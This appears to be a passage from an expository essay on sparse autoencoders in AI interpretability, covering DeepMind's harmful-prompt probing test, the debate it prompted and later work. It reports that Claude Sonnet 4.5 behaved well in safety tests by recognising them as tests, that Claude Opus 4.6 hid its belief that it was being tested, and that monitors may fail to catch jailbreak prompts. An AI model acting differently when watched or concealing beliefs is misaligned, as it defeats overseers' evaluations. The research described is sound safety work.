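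Its encoder turns an activation *h* into a much longer list *z* of feature strengths, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to rebuild *h*. Training minimises

‖*h* − (*b* + *Dz*)‖² + *λ*Ω(*z*),

where *D* contains the directions, *b* is a fixed offset, Ω penalises the use of many features or large strengths, and *λ* sets the weight of that penalty.

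Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the directions are (1, 0) for French, (0.6, 0.8) for cooking and (−0.6, 0.8) for law. A French recipe might produce the activation (1.6, 0.8), which equals one unit of French plus one of cooking, but also 2.2 units of French plus one of law. A penalty on total strength favours French and cooking, because their total is 2 rather than 3.2. Real autoencoders have thousands or even a million features, and people work out what each one means afterwards from the texts that activate it.

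A sparse autoencoder can rebuild a model's activations accurately from few features without having found the concepts the model uses, and nobody has a list of those concepts to check the features against. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the team regretted having measured progress by reconstruction and sparsity instead of by useful tasks.

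### The harmful-intent test

In a March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from that team described such a task, detecting whether a user's prompt had harmful intent. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, text designed to get around a model's refusals. Some of the harmless ones looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. Another 3,850 prompts came from different sources and used different jailbreaks and disguises.

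The team compared probes that could use only a few autoencoder features with a baseline linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. They expected the linear probe to do well on familiar prompts but the autoencoder probes to do better on new ones, because a rule built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

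The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and over 0.999 on new ones, where the score is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders also lost relevant information. A linear probe trained on the activations they rebuilt scored about 0.05 lower on new prompts than one trained on the originals.

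The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. The team had used one of their features to discover that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They corrected this before training the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned to look for question marks. A commenter on the post raised a deeper objection, that the model's own concept of harm might differ subtly from the one in the datasets. An autoencoder could then represent the model's concept perfectly and still do worse than the probe. The commenter suggested testing whether the autoencoder's features predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request.

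Smith and colleagues called the probing results disheartening but not enough on their own to justify changing direction. They also cited failures elsewhere in removing knowledge from models, steering model behaviour and probing in other ways. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, had found that simple methods could match the apparent advantages of autoencoder probes. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recalled that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but that promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong baseline.

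The DeepMind team reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were a great advance, good uses should be easier to find. The team lowered the priority of basic research on them and planned to study how training changes models, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason in writing. It said it was not committing to give up on autoencoders and that further work on their flaws would be valuable.

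### What the critics disputed

Tom McGrath replied that unsupervised learning, which needs no labels, was the only way to learn something new about a model. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, agreed that finding the unexpected was still promising. But people had also hoped for a complete, crisp list of a model's concepts, and he thought such a list should have done better on this task.

Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thought the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they use few concepts, which might not be true even with a perfect autoencoder. He also argued that when a simple probe does better, researchers should become less optimistic about interpretability as a whole, since using a probe as a classifier requires no understanding of the model. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the post, replied that he had done so.

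Marks was right that the test could not show whether the autoencoders had found the model's own concepts. But the DeepMind team also had to decide what to work on, and a method that needed far fewer resources had worked better, which mattered for that decision. Marks agreed that people who had hoped for an exhaustive and accurate account of a model's computation had good reason to be disappointed.

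### Sparse autoencoders since March 2025

By December 2025 the DeepMind team had also given up complete reverse-engineering of networks as its main goal. Its leading example of the alternative was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour in safety tests because it could often recognise them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it.

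That month Google DeepMind also released a large new collection of autoencoders, described in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, covering every layer of all ten models in the Gemma 3 family. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Gemma Scope 2* that they did so because of a surge in studies using autoencoders to explain complex behaviour. The team was still supplying autoencoders, although it no longer put much effort into improving them.

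Other researchers had found uses that did not require a complete list of concepts. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025) studied models that become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Wang and colleagues found single persona-like features that could increase or reduce the misalignment. Anthropic used an autoencoder to inspect Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, and *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on its methods, lists features for "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* reported in June 2026 that researchers in its fellowship programme were developing a new kind of autoencoder.

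Evidence about whether the features are real remains mixed. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of them. But such figures depend heavily on the set-up. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, describe another artificial test in which recovery fell from 98.4 to 23.4 percent when the autoencoder used 50 features at a time instead of 20. More encouragingly, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that many features found by small autoencoders reappear in all larger ones, across sizes from 512 to 131,072 features, and argues for making autoencoders bigger.

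In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), autoencoders and ordinary probes both scored 92.21 percent on simple classification, repeating the earlier null result. A slower method of finding sparse features beat the ordinary probe on six of eight datasets, but its average gain across all eight was only 0.2 percentage points. After reviewing 138 studies, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a probe when researchers already know what they want to detect. They see a stronger case for autoencoders when researchers want to discover something new or reuse one set of features for many questions. The DeepMind team had reached a similar conclusion.

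A more radical challenge came from Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in a much-studied early image model. After ordinary improvements to the model's architecture, at least 99 percent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. If language models are similar, researchers may not need autoencoders to interpret them. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied neurons in language models directly. Their coauthor McGrath had defended unsupervised methods in March 2025. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) reports that removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9 percent, but notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows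 whether this holds for their unpublished architectures.

### Why one team could change so quickly

The DeepMind team changed course after about a year of intensive work, and its stated reasons are strong evidence that experiments caused the change. The linear probe probably contributed most, because it gave the team an alternative that took little compute and was nearly perfect, whereas researchers often have to search for an alternative after an impossibility theorem. By September 2025, Nanda was telling 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

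The test also measured the detection of harmful prompts, which the team wanted for its own sake. Researchers could have disputed the assumptions of a theorem about recovering features, but a monitor that misses more harmful prompts is worse whatever the reason. The people who ran the experiment could also choose their own next project, so they did not have to persuade another group to give up its method, and their skills transferred easily.

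Besides experimental results, the team's December account attributes the change to more capable models, which gave the team more interesting behaviour to study, and to the possibility of artificial general intelligence within two to five years. These reasons apply more to the decision to give up complete reverse-engineering than to the earlier decision about autoencoders.

Responding quickly to such tests can also be a mistake. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody could have predicted the practical benefits of Newton's or Darwin's theories before they existed, let alone planned for benefits within ten years. Neural networks would have done badly on many practical tests in 1969. The DeepMind team accepts that ambitious work might succeed with more time, and admits that fundamental flaws in autoencoders are extremely hard to tell from fixable ones.

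The proof and the experiments on CCS make up for each other's limits. The proof established that the loss could not guarantee truth on any model, but it left open whether training would go wrong. It did in experiments, though only on a few models and prompts. No comparable theorem supports the case against sparse autoencoders.

One team's decision to change direction did not end the agenda, but the field narrowed its hopes from a complete list of a model's concepts to a tool for exploration. Some researchers have also kept the basic training method and replaced the features with written descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic's *Natural Language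 Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the output of earlier tools, including sparse autoencoders, was still hard to read.

The new method revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so. Burns and colleagues had hoped to find this kind of hidden belief. The training does not require the descriptions to be true, so the researchers checked these cases by other means. The researchers included Kantamneni, whose experiments had counted against sparse autoencoders, and Marks, who had disputed what such experiments showed.
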